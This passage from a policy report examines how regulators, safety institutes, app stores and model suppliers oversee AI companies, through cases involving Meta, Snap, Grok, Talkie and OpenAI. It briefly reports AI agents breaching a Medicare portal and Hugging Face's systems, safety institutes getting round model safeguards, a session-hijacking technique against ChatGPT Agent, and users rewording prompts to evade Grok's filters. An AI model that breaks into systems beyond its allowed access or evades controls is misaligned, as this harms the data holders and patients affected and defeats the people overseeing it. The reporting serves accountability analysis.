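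These were real improvements, but users still had to object to stay out, whereas Noyb had wanted Meta to ask for permission first. The talks in Britain were shorter, and Meta resumed its plans there in September 2024. The ICO said it had not approved them.

The Board's opinion is the most useful public product of the case because it set out general criteria that any developer could read, without revealing what Meta had told the DPC in confidence. If the DPC had relied only on its talks with Meta, other companies would have learned that Meta had paused but not what they should do differently.

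### Snap's risk assessment

The ICO left a much fuller record of its dealings with Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat. Snap is a deployer whose chatbot, My AI, runs on OpenAI's models. Snap launched My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for everyone in Britain on 19 April, the day before a meeting that Snap had requested with the ICO.

British law requires a company to assess the dangers before it starts a risky new use of personal data. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), when officials informally asked to see Snap's assessment, the company replied that it was a "live document" and that it would prefer to answer some general questions from an ICO blog post. On 19 May the ICO sent a formal notice demanding every version. Snap handed over the latest one a week later, redacted copies of the earlier ones on 31 May, and full copies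 of all four on 5 June, 17 days after the notice.

Every version of Snap's assessment of My AI recorded a high remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 and marked it as "accepted". A company that reaches that conclusion has to consult the regulator before it goes ahead, and Snap had not done so. The ICO opened an investigation in June. In October it announced a preliminary notice threatening to stop My AI from using British users' data until Snap produced an adequate assessment. ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) cautioned that nobody should yet conclude that Snap had broken the law.

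Snap sent a far more detailed assessment within seven weeks. It also said that the "high" rating should have been "medium" and that its staff had copied the error from one version to the next without noticing. The ICO noted inconsistencies in Snap's account but accepted the explanation, which a senior executive had supported with a signed statement. It closed the case in May 2024 without an order or a fine and published a redacted decision the following month.

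The ICO mainly secured better paperwork. It found that Snap's new assessment met the legal requirements, but made no finding about the rest of My AI's use of data. Snap also changed its privacy policy and the notice that new users see, but the decision contains no evidence on whether teenagers had safer conversations afterwards. Snap paid no penalty for running the chatbot for almost nine months on an assessment the ICO provisionally thought inadequate.

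In *Insights from the ICO's Snap decision on GenAI enforcement*, the law firm Slaughter and May saw a risk that companies would comply only once the ICO stepped in. It added that Snap had raised My AI with the ICO first, so the mild outcome might be a reward for coming forward. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told the industry to deal with data protection risks before bringing products to market. A deployer that wants to follow that advice can read the Snap decision to see what the ICO accepted, and can learn more from it than from the DPC's paragraph on Meta.

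### X in the Irish High Court

X did not give the DPC the chance that Meta had given it. From 7 May 2024 the company used public posts by European users to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. After long talks with X failed to resolve the matter, the DPC asked the Irish High Court in August for an urgent order to suspend or restrict the processing. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) reports that the DPC had never used this power before, and that no lead authority in Europe had taken such a step.

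X agreed on 8 August to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September X made the undertaking permanent and the court struck out the case, as the Data Protection Commission (2024) announced. Because X gave the undertaking to the court, the court can punish a breach as contempt.

The judge never ruled on whether X had broken the law. On 8 August she said that X had accepted that extra safeguards were necessary but had introduced them months after it began using the data, and that she understood the data was already being used to train Grok. The DPC's announcements do not explain what happened to a model already trained on the posts. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European posts for training.

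### Grok's image tools

A much more serious dispute over Grok followed in late 2025 and early 2026, when X users found that they could post a photograph of a real person and tell Grok to undress that person. Some did this to children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

Regulators in many countries reacted within days. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself (RTTNews, *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*). It opened a public investigation on 12 January. The ICO contacted X and xAI on 7 January (RPC, *ICO opens formal investigations into X's data processing regarding Grok AI*, 2026) and announced formal investigations of both on 3 February (ICO, 2026). California's attorney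 general published a cease and desist letter to xAI on 16 January (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The European Commission opened a case that month under the Digital Services Act, and the DPC followed on 17 February after weeks of talks with X (Data Protection Commission, 2026). European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok's Sexualised AI Deepfakes* also lists a raid on X's Paris offices in a criminal investigation, and bans on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia. Meanwhile, Apple was dealing privately with xAI over Grok's place in its App Store.

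X restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January. A few days later it announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X took both steps before any of these authorities had made a finding, and before most had opened a case. Because so many authorities were acting at once and newspapers were covering the story daily, it is unclear which of them X was responding to.

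The regulators' cases continued after the restrictions. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in October that investigators had found Grok still making sexualised images even when users said that the subjects had not consented. The article does not date the tests. Ofcom had made no findings by then and hoped to publish an update before the end of the year. The Commission had not decided its case by early December. Vergnolle, a law scholar, argues that the images should have been foreseeable, since the Act already requires the largest platforms to assess risks from their own services. None of the three annual risk reports X published assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse material on X as "low risk".

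Ofcom also handled one problem privately during its public investigation of X. Its investigators found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on the platform. They told the company, which closed the gap at once, and Ofcom dropped that part of the investigation without deciding whether X had broken the law. The public learned of the fault and the repair on 14 October from Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). This is a good way to handle a fault that is easy to exploit and quick to fix, because a longer argument over liability would not have helped the children who had been able to see the material.

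Ofcom refused a request for the records of its urgent first contact with X in January (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). British law forbids it to release what it learns about a business through its online safety work unless the business consents or a specific exception applies. Officials may not weigh the public interest in disclosure. The rule protects X even if publication would harm nobody, which makes it closer to American bank secrecy than seems necessary for a case about a chatbot.

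### Published agreements with attorneys general

American state attorneys general have preferred to negotiate settlements and publish the terms. In September 2024 Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records for medical staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that its software almost never invented something dangerous. Attorney General Ken Paxton concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate.

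Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. For five years it must explain how it calculates any accuracy figure it advertises, or have an independent auditor check the figure. It must also warn hospitals about harmful uses of its products that it knows of or should know of. The agreement shows other deployers which kind of claim can attract an investigation. But an overseer can write its own press release even when both sides negotiate the text of the settlement. Pieces complained that Paxton's release accused it of more than the agreement did, and readers who saw only the release would have got a harsher impression of the company.

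The agreement with OpenAI was far more ambitious. Attorneys general supervise charities, and a non-profit controlled OpenAI, so Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, both had a say in its restructuring. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control, but it dropped that part in May 2025 after months of talks with both offices. On 28 October 2025 Delaware stated that it did not object to the revised plan, and California signed a memorandum of understanding.

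Under the published terms, OpenAI's non-profit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. On safety questions, the directors must consider OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' returns. OpenAI must also give notice of important changes to its governance.

No AI law in either state gave the attorneys general such powers over a developer. They obtained the terms because OpenAI needed them not to sue. SoftBank, its largest new investor, could cut its investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025, so even a lawsuit OpenAI expected to win could have been ruinous. American bank supervisors get the same kind of leverage from a pending merger. The leverage ends when the deal closes, and the attorneys general then have to rely on the written terms. The most important term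 gives the power to stop a release to a committee that deliberates in private.

### Comparing the cases

The dates below suggest that speed depended less on secrecy than on what the overseer could stop.

| Case | What the company faced | Time until it changed course | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | A published ban | 4 weeks | A court annulled the later fine |
| Snap's My AI, 2023 | A published preliminary notice | 7 weeks, or 7 months after the first meeting | The ICO closed the case without a penalty |
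| Meta's AI training, 2024 | Private talks and public complaints | About 3 months | Meta began training a year later with more safeguards |
| Grok's training, 2024 | An urgent court application | The same day | X gave a permanent undertaking |
| Grok's images, 2026 | Public outrage, bans abroad and several inquiries | Less than 2 weeks | Ofcom and the Commission had yet to decide |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–25 | A possible lawsuit that would delay the deal | About 5 months | Two states published the agreed terms |

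In most of these cases the overseer threatened to halt a product, a use of data or a corporate deal. No company in the table changed course because of a final fine. The only fine came after the changes and was later overturned. This fits the calculation about Wills's proposed supervisor, in which the cost of a delayed release influenced a company more than a secret fine did.

Meta and OpenAI consulted officials before they acted, and private talks achieved a good deal with both. X and Snap had already launched, and informal requests to both failed until the regulator used a legal power. Timing may explain the difference, since it is easier to change a plan than a running service. But companies that consult early may also be the ones most willing to change, a selection effect that also made the EPA's voluntary programmes look better than they were.

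The way these cases became public also distorts the comparison. When private talks succeed, a regulator may announce it, as the DPC did with Meta, or may say nothing. When talks fail and the regulator goes to court, people remember the case as litigation. The DPC's "extensive engagement" with X in 2024 was private pressure that did not work, yet the outcome is usually credited to the court application. Private talks that fail and lead to no further action leave no public record. The table covers few cases, all involving prominent companies and most concerning personal data, so it cannot show how often either method works.

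Data protection cases may also be easier than safety cases. A regulator can tell a company to stop using certain posts and can check fairly easily whether it has published an objection form. Ordering a company to stop its agents from attacking other people's computers is much harder, because nobody can be sure that a fix has worked. Only testing can reduce that uncertainty, and the public bodies most skilled at testing have the least power to require it.

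### Testing in confidence

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American equivalent, part of the standards agency NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year. Developers let both institutes test models before release, often with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The testers try, for example, to get a model to help with biological weapons or hacking, or to break through its safeguards. They report privately to the developer so that it can fix problems before attackers find them.

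In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That autumn, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published reports on both. The institutes do not publish everything they find. In December 2025, the British institute released a report that drew on tests of more than 30 models but mostly presented the results as trends, without naming the models.

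Companies can fix flaws very quickly when AI safety institutes report them privately. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In the same month Anthropic reported that the institutes had found ways around its safeguards, including one that led it to redesign part of them.

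These accounts come from the companies, which could choose the episodes that reflected well on them. They also concern flaws that a developer wants to fix anyway, because customers will leave a product that lets strangers into their accounts. A finding that would delay a profitable release would be a harder test. The institute cannot escalate, so *e* in the earlier calculation is close to zero, and a developer that considers only money will make only the fixes that pay for themselves.

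A company can also refuse access altogether. The British institute has no legal right to demand a model, and CAISI's agreements are voluntary. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading developers had not given the British institute the pre-release access that the British government thought they had promised. When refused, the institute can complain to ministers, test the public version after release, or publicise the refusal, though publicity may make other developers warier of cooperating. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can seek a fine for a refusal.

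An institute could put public pressure on developers without disclosing its test results. It could publish which models it tested before release, how many days it had for each, and whether the developer switched off the safeguards for the test. Developers that refused to cooperate would then risk some embarrassment.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California and New York have written the split between private and public information into law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

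| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes | Its safety framework and a report on each new model | Its safety framework |
| The developer tells officials | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and summaries of the risks from models it uses internally | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Officials who receive reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
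| Officials publish | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 | An annual report |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

This resembles the combination of confidential reports and public sanctions that did best in the earlier calculation. California can also fine a developer that does not follow its own published framework or that makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. New York has assigned oversight to the department that supervises its banks, whose examiners are used to handling confidential files.

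The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty for hiding an incident would do little to deter a developer that expected €30 million in reputational damage if the incident were reported, as in the earlier example. California's whistleblower protections may do more, because they make it more likely that someone else will report the incident first.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers the theft of a model, or the loss of control over one, only if somebody is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. Unless the agents' conduct counted as deception under this definition,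 OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the break-in, much as it could in Europe. Even if OpenAI had to report it, California's anonymous summary would not have told Hugging Face's users that anything had happened.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear of it until September. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported in November that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

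During those months officials had no reason to look for the weakness the agent had used or to check whether anyone else had used it. They could not judge what patients needed to know, and the logs that might have answered these questions become harder to obtain as systems overwrite them. A government also has to investigate before it can establish that harm was minor. If the agent had taken records that criminals could exploit, patients would have lost three months in which to protect themselves.

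Australia's privacy law requires notice of serious data breaches, but it puts the duty on the organisation that holds the data. That works when a hospital discovers a breach of its own files, but not when an AI agent gets into them and the agent's developer finds out without the hospital knowing. A rule for AI agents would have to require the developer to tell both the victim and the regulator, before anyone has determined whether the breach was serious.

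A deadline alone might not have been enough, because California's 15 days begin when a developer discovers an incident. If OpenAI knew in June, a strict deadline would have required it to tell the Australian government by early July. If its staff did not notice what the agent had done until September, the same deadline would have made no difference, and the law would instead have needed to require developers to keep and review logs of what agents do on other people's systems.

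## App stores and model suppliers as overseers

While regulators in several countries were questioning X and xAI about Grok's sexualised images in January 2026, Apple was privately threatening to remove Grok from its App Store. xAI needs the store to reach iPhone users, which gives Apple a power over the company that most regulators lack.

AI companies depend on other kinds of private firms in the same way. Model suppliers such as OpenAI publish usage policies that every business building on their models must follow. Cloud hosts and payment firms also set conditions. In January 2021 Amazon's cloud business stopped hosting the social network Parler over violent posts, after about a day's notice. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, told its users in May 2025 that its card processor was dropping it because it allowed explicit content.

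Governments sometimes order companies to oversee other companies. *The New Gatekeepers* (2020), by Rory Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, describes how US agencies make the largest companies inspect and discipline their business partners. Citibank, for example, has to audit call centres for deceptive sales practices. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission requires Facebook to cut off app makers that will not certify that they follow Facebook's rules. Apple has mostly dealt with AI companies under its own rules rather than government orders, although politicians and journalists have often pushed it to apply those rules.

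### From complaint to appeal

Apple reviews apps and updates before they go on sale, and OpenAI monitors how businesses use its models. Many faults still become known only through journalists and campaigners. Like many regulators, the store or supplier then usually starts by sending the company a private notice, sometimes with a deadline. An app store can refuse an update that does not fully fix the problem, which leaves the old version on sale but stops the company from releasing anything new.

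If the company still does not comply, the store can remove the app. New users can no longer download it, but people who already have it can usually keep using it. The store can also close the company's account, which takes down everything the company offers there. The company can appeal, though Apple's appeals go to its own App Review Board.

Apple sometimes skips the early steps. According to MacRumors' *Telegram Briefly Removed From App Store* (2026), Apple removed the messaging app Telegram without warning in August 2026 and restored it about 40 minutes later. Apple said publicly that it had found child sexual abuse material, and that Telegram had deleted the material and banned the user responsible. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, complained that Apple had acted before contacting the company and that somebody had manipulated Apple into overreacting (MacRumors, 2026). Apple did not comment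 on that claim.

Appeals can fail too. *Apple destroyed four years of work and never told us why* describes how Apple moved to close a six-person team's developer account in May 2026 for "dishonest or fraudulent activity". The team asked six times over three months what it had done wrong, and the board replied twice with the same template. This is only the team's side of the dispute, and Apple may have had evidence of fraud that it did not want to reveal, but an honest company cannot correct a fault without knowing what it is.

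### Apple's private warning to xAI

Apple confirmed the threat in a letter of 30 January 2026 to Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, who had publicly urged Apple and Google that month to remove X and Grok. The public learned of the threat about 11 weeks later, in April, when NBC News reported on the letter, which it had obtained.

The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* (2026) reports that Apple decided X and Grok both broke its guidelines and demanded a plan for moderating content. Apple rejected xAI's first revision because the "changes didn't go far enough". It then accepted X's next changes but not Grok's. Apple said it told the company to make further changes "or the app could be removed from the App Store" (MacTech, 2026), and it approved a later version of Grok. All of this happened before Apple wrote its letter, so the exchange took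 less than a month.

It is less certain how much of the improvement was due to Apple. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) calls Apple the instigator of xAI's changes, but this goes further than the evidence, since Ofcom and other authorities were pressing X in the same weeks. Apple also had a reason to present itself as firm. The senators had warned that doing nothing would undermine its claims, in public and in court, that its store is safer than downloading apps directly, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. Still, Apple could keep each inadequate version of Grok out of the store, which the regulators could not do that month.

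The fix was incomplete. MacRumors reports that NBC News could still get similar images from Grok in April, and that some users had reworded their prompts to evade the safeguards. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found that Grok's own iPhone and Android apps blocked its attempts to undress women in photographs. But the group's *Dangerous by Design* also describes an iPhone app called Uncensored AI, which sent its users' images to xAI for processing. When testers uploaded a picture of a clothed woman, the app showed her topless. The app's maker said he hadn't known Grok could produce such content, and he tightened his own settings.

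Apple had pressed xAI as a deployer, over the Grok app. The same model could still reach iPhone users through other companies' apps, and Apple would have had to find and correct those one at a time. A regulator with authority over developers could have told xAI to fix the model for all users.

### Talkie's two removals

Talkie lets people chat with invented characters, often romantically. The Chinese developer MiniMax owns it and runs it through a Singapore subsidiary, Subsup. Talkie had about 11 million monthly users in October 2026. Together with its Chinese version, it brought in more than 60 percent of MiniMax's income in 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026).

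In November 2026 reporters from ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, and the UK-based Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked Apple for comment on their findings about Talkie, MiniMax's AI chatbot app. Parents had told them of sexual and abusive conversations between children and the app's characters. Apple removed Talkie worldwide, citing sexual content (Prokerala, *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns*, 2026). On 17 and 18 November, a week before the story ran, the app disappeared from all 51 national stores that carried it, according to tracking data in Faisal's *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (2026).

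The removal took effect quickly, but installed copies kept working, and new users could still reach Talkie through its website or Google Play, where it had more than 50 million downloads. MiniMax did not respond to the reporters, and there is no sign yet that it has changed how the characters behave. By contrast, Apple kept Grok on sale and got a safer version of it.

Apple's reason also covered only part of what the reporters had found. MiniMax's documents showed that it aimed to "continuously deepen emotional bonds" with users, and that its engineers marked down chatbots that could not keep a conversation going. Users averaged more than 70 minutes a day on the app. An app reviewer who tries a chatbot for a few minutes might notice a sexual message but would not learn any of this. Removing an app also does not settle what happens to the children's conversations, and Faisal notes that patents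 held by MiniMax subsidiaries describe ways of training models on such chats. A data protection authority could demand the records and order the company to delete them.

Apple had removed Talkie before. Chen's *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store* attributed the removal at the time to unspecified "technical reasons". The later reports explain that Apple acted in 2024 because users had posted objectionable content. MiniMax released a new version in 2025, and parents who had seen only the original explanation had no reason to be wary of it. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, did publish a guide warning that young people could find unsuitable content on Talkie. Its survey found that about 50,000 Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used the app, which was rated 18+ but let users state their own age.

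Other companion apps have left Apple's store since mid-October, though it is unclear whether Apple removed them or their makers withdrew. China tells companies more about what it expects. In July it banned intimate AI relationships for minors and ordered platforms to limit emotional dependence. In response, ByteDance and Alibaba switched off humanlike characters in their apps. The rules angered many adult users who had grown attached to those characters.

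### OpenAI and the teddy bear

Kumma is a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy, a Singapore company that used OpenAI's models. In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported that the bear had told testers how to find and light matches. In conversations lasting up to an hour, it had also discussed sexual practices in detail when testers raised the subject, and had brought up other practices itself.

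OpenAI had cut off FoloToy by 14 November. It told reporters that its policies forbid any use that endangers or sexualises minors and that "these rules apply to every developer using our API [programming interface]", according to FOX Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. Unlike Apple's removal of Talkie, the cutoff could affect products that families already owned, because the toy needed the internet to answer.

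But FoloToy could change suppliers. AFP reported, citing the company's website, that the bear now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by ByteDance. If several suppliers offer similar models, a deployer threatened by one can switch to another, which may know nothing about the earlier complaint. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) reported that PIRG's R.J. Cross welcomed the withdrawal of the bear but called it "far from a systemic fix".

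OpenAI confirmed FoloToy's suspension because PIRG had already published the bear's answers. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) shows how the case then contributed to a wider public warning about AI toys. If OpenAI's own monitoring had caught the problem first, the company could have dropped FoloToy without telling anyone.

Suppliers publish enforcement reports, mostly about people who set out to do harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* reports that the company disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, including covert propaganda campaigns and scams. Anthropic publishes similar case studies, along with totals of banned accounts and appeals. These reports can help other suppliers recognise the same attackers, but they reveal much less about ordinary businesses that built an unsafe product. Totals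 of banned accounts do not distinguish one person from a company with a million customers, and parents cannot look up which toy makers a supplier has warned.

### How a private overseer differs from a regulator

Van Loo thinks large firms are promising enforcers because regulators have few inspectors and the firms already deal with the companies that need watching. He also warns that a poorly designed system would give these firms broad authority with little accountability. The AI cases support both points.

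A public regulator usually has to explain a binding order, at least to the company, and the company can ask a court whether the order was lawful. Apple and OpenAI have no general duty to explain their decisions to the public. A company can sue them, but normally for breaking a contract or competition law, and their contracts leave the store or supplier a lot of freedom. When Parler sued Amazon in 2021, a federal judge refused to order Amazon to resume hosting Parler while the case continued.

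The private sanction also takes effect immediately. Suppose a chatbot feature earns a company €1 million a month. If a regulator takes 19 months to impose a €15 million fine, as Italy did with OpenAI, the company comes out €4 million ahead. If an app store removes the app after a week, the company has earned about €250,000 and gets no new customers from that store. This speed also makes mistakes more damaging, since a small company may run out of money before anyone reviews the decision.

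Private overseers also have commercial interests in the outcome. In early 2026 the Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's and Google's app stores for terms such as "nudify". About 40 percent of the apps it tested could undress a woman in a photograph or show her scantily clad. In three of the Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement for such an app, and Apple sells those advertisements. The apps it found had earned more than $122 million over their lifetimes, but commission on that would be a few tens of millions of dollars at most, which is tiny for Apple or Google. The conflict is more serious with popular apps such as X, because removing them would annoy millions of customers.

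Apple and OpenAI also have ties to particular AI companies. Musk's companies had sued Apple in August 2025, accusing it of favouring ChatGPT over Grok in the App Store, so either leniency or severity towards Grok could have looked self-interested. OpenAI had announced a partnership with the toy maker Mattel five months before it suspended FoloToy. Neither fact shows that Apple or OpenAI made the wrong decision, and the evidence against both products was strong. The motive was clearer in June 2025, when Anthropic cut the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to its models at short notice amid reports that OpenAI would buy it. An Anthropic founder said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. A supplier is normally free to choose its customers, whereas a bank examiner who restricted a bank for a similar reason would be abusing public power.

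### What EU law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act gives app makers some of the protection they would have against a regulator. A hosting service that takes down a customer's content or closes its account must send the customer a statement of reasons by the time the restriction starts. The statement must set out the facts, the rule applied, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. Large online platforms, including both app stores, must also handle complaints free of charge and send their statements to a public database. The Act requires platforms to enforce their terms objectively and proportionately. Customers can take a dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision does not bind the platform.

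These duties fit the AI cases unevenly:

| Decision | Does EU law require reasons for the company? | What reaches the public database? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's warning to xAI | No, because a warning restricts nothing yet | Nothing |
| Apple's refusal of a Grok update | Unclear, because the update was never on sale | Probably nothing |
| Apple's removal of Talkie from its EU stores | Yes | An entry that need not identify the app |
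| OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy | Probably not, because supplying a model is not clearly hosting | Probably nothing |

The law applies only once a platform imposes a restriction, and most private pressure comes before that. A 2019 EU regulation on platforms and their business customers also requires platforms to give reasons, and usually 30 days' notice before they end their service. But it protects only businesses established in the EU, which excludes both Subsup and FoloToy. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal it.

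The Commission can also supervise the app stores. In October 2025 it asked Apple and Google how they keep minors from downloading harmful apps, including ones that undress people in photographs, and how they apply age ratings. This lets a public body check the private overseers' work without inspecting every app.

### Private handling or publication

Apple got changes from xAI within a month, and private handling may have helped, since xAI did not have to defend each failed version in public. But OpenAI also acted within days under public scrutiny. As in the regulators' cases, the speed came mainly from what the overseer could withhold rather than from secrecy.

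The risk of false accusations is a better argument for privacy. Apple's statement about Telegram linked an app with a vast number of users to child abuse material because of one account. Rivals or extortionists could plant such material. An app store should therefore normally investigate before it announces anything, unless users are in immediate danger. Much of the evidence also consists of private conversations, some with children, but a public notice of the decision can name the app and the broken rule without including the messages.

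Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether stores treat rivals alike. The senators complained that Apple and Google had been much quicker to remove apps for reporting immigration enforcement, after government pressure, than to act on Grok. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found 47 undressing apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's (Campaign for Accountability, *TTP Report*, 2026). Apple said it had removed 24, and Google would not say how many it had taken down (Engadget, *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*, 2026). In April Apple removed another 15 after the group and Bloomberg pointed them out.

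Some of the apps left on sale may have been within the rules. A lawyer for one of them, Reface, told the Tech Transparency Project that Google had investigated it after the January report and found it fully compliant. Google published no decision, so other companies and critics could not see how it had distinguished permitted apps from prohibited ones.

Users lose the most when a store gives no reason or a misleading one. In the Talkie case, a notice in 2024 naming the app and the kind of content that led to its removal would not have exposed any child's conversations. Families with the app installed could have deleted it, and Google could have checked whether the version in its own store had the same fault. The reasons for publishing are weaker when a store privately threatens a company and gets a fix, because users no longer need the warning if the fix works. Apple could still publish a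 short account, similar to the one it gave the three senators, once it has tested the new version.

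## Capture and overreach

Public regulators, like Apple in its dealings with xAI, do much of their work in private. This secrecy can hide an official going easy on a company or pressing it to do something the law does not require. From outside, both look like a cooperative relationship between the company and the regulator.

### Why officials go soft

In *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), Beim told a US Senate committee that people use "capture" to mean two things. In the strong form, a regulator gives companies something they want, such as protection from competitors, while in the weak form it doesn't enforce the rules firmly. In John Scholz's pollution example of weak capture, the agency stays flexible while the firm evades the rules, so only 50 tons of sulfur are removed instead of 100.

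Beim, a former investment banker who taught at Columbia Business School, studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from the inside in 2009. He found a great deal of the weak form of capture, but no evidence that the bank put the industry's interests ahead of the public's.

He blamed part of the problem on regulators knowing less than the firms they oversee. Around 1980, when he worked at Bankers Trust, New York Fed officials asked him to explain swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. After he had spent several hours explaining them, the officials still understood swaps far less well than the traders did. A regulator can demand documents, but it needs the company's staff to explain them, and staff explain less when relations turn hostile. AI Office officials who ask a developer how it monitors its agents are in much the same position.

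Beim also believed that all bright mid-career regulators hope for a job at one of the companies they oversee. He wanted Congress to ban regulators from working in the industry for three years after they leave their posts. Tarullo is less convinced, because banks have good reason to hire rigorous regulators rather than lenient ones.

Daily contact can have the same effect even without any hope of a job, since people want to get along with those they see every day. One New York Fed manager told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to take the remark out of his report, and he refused.

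Tarullo points out that a bank always knows when a supervisor has gone too far, and it can complain to the supervisor's superiors or to a friendly member of Congress. But the public cannot see when a supervisor has done too little.

### Recordings from the New York Fed

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as one of its new expert examiners at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life reported on the recordings in 2014.

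Much of the material concerns a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander in January 2012. Goldman agreed to hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, for a fee that Michael Silva, the Fed's team leader, put at $40 million. This reduced the capital Santander needed at a time when European regulators were demanding more. Silva thought the deal was "legal but shady".

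Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to tell the Fed about the deal and receive a "no objection". A Goldman executive said the clause was there for Goldman's own benefit, and the officials did not press the point. Afterwards one examiner worried that pushing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals. The team discussed sending a letter of concern that would not require Goldman to do anything. It is unclear from the recordings whether they sent it.

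Segarra had also concluded that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. Her boss spent 40 minutes trying to change her mind, and the New York Fed dismissed her the following week, citing her performance. William Dudley, its president, later told senators that a committee had "fully vetted" her finding before reversing it, according to Truthout's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra’s Finding on Goldman*. A judge threw out her lawsuit because the law she relied on protects examiners who disclose protected information to a third party, not those whose superiors ask them to alter it (ProPublica's *Judge Tosses Retaliation Lawsuit by Fired N.Y. Fed Examiner*).

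Segarra chose what to record, and some colleagues found her abrasive, so her account is partly one side of a workplace dispute. But Beim had heard similar complaints from dozens of staff three years earlier. The examiner's worry about discouraging disclosure is also the standard argument for confidentiality. Goldman was legally required to answer the Fed's questions, so the team could have demanded the information it was worried about losing.

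### What the data on examiners show

Segarra's case involved one team at one bank, but American banking law allows researchers to compare examiners on a much larger scale. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns at many smaller state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The turns follow a set schedule, so these banks cannot arrange for the more lenient examiner when they are in trouble.

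Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and state examiners 38 percent. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal downgrades. Federal and state examiners differed most on the score for management, which leaves the most room for judgment. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital during federal turns, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

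Tougher ratings are not necessarily more accurate. But more banks failed in the states whose examiners were most lenient compared with federal examiners, and a bank was more likely to fail later if state examiners had rated it much better than federal examiners did. These comparisons are less reliable than the ones based on the rotation, because states and banks differ in many ways.

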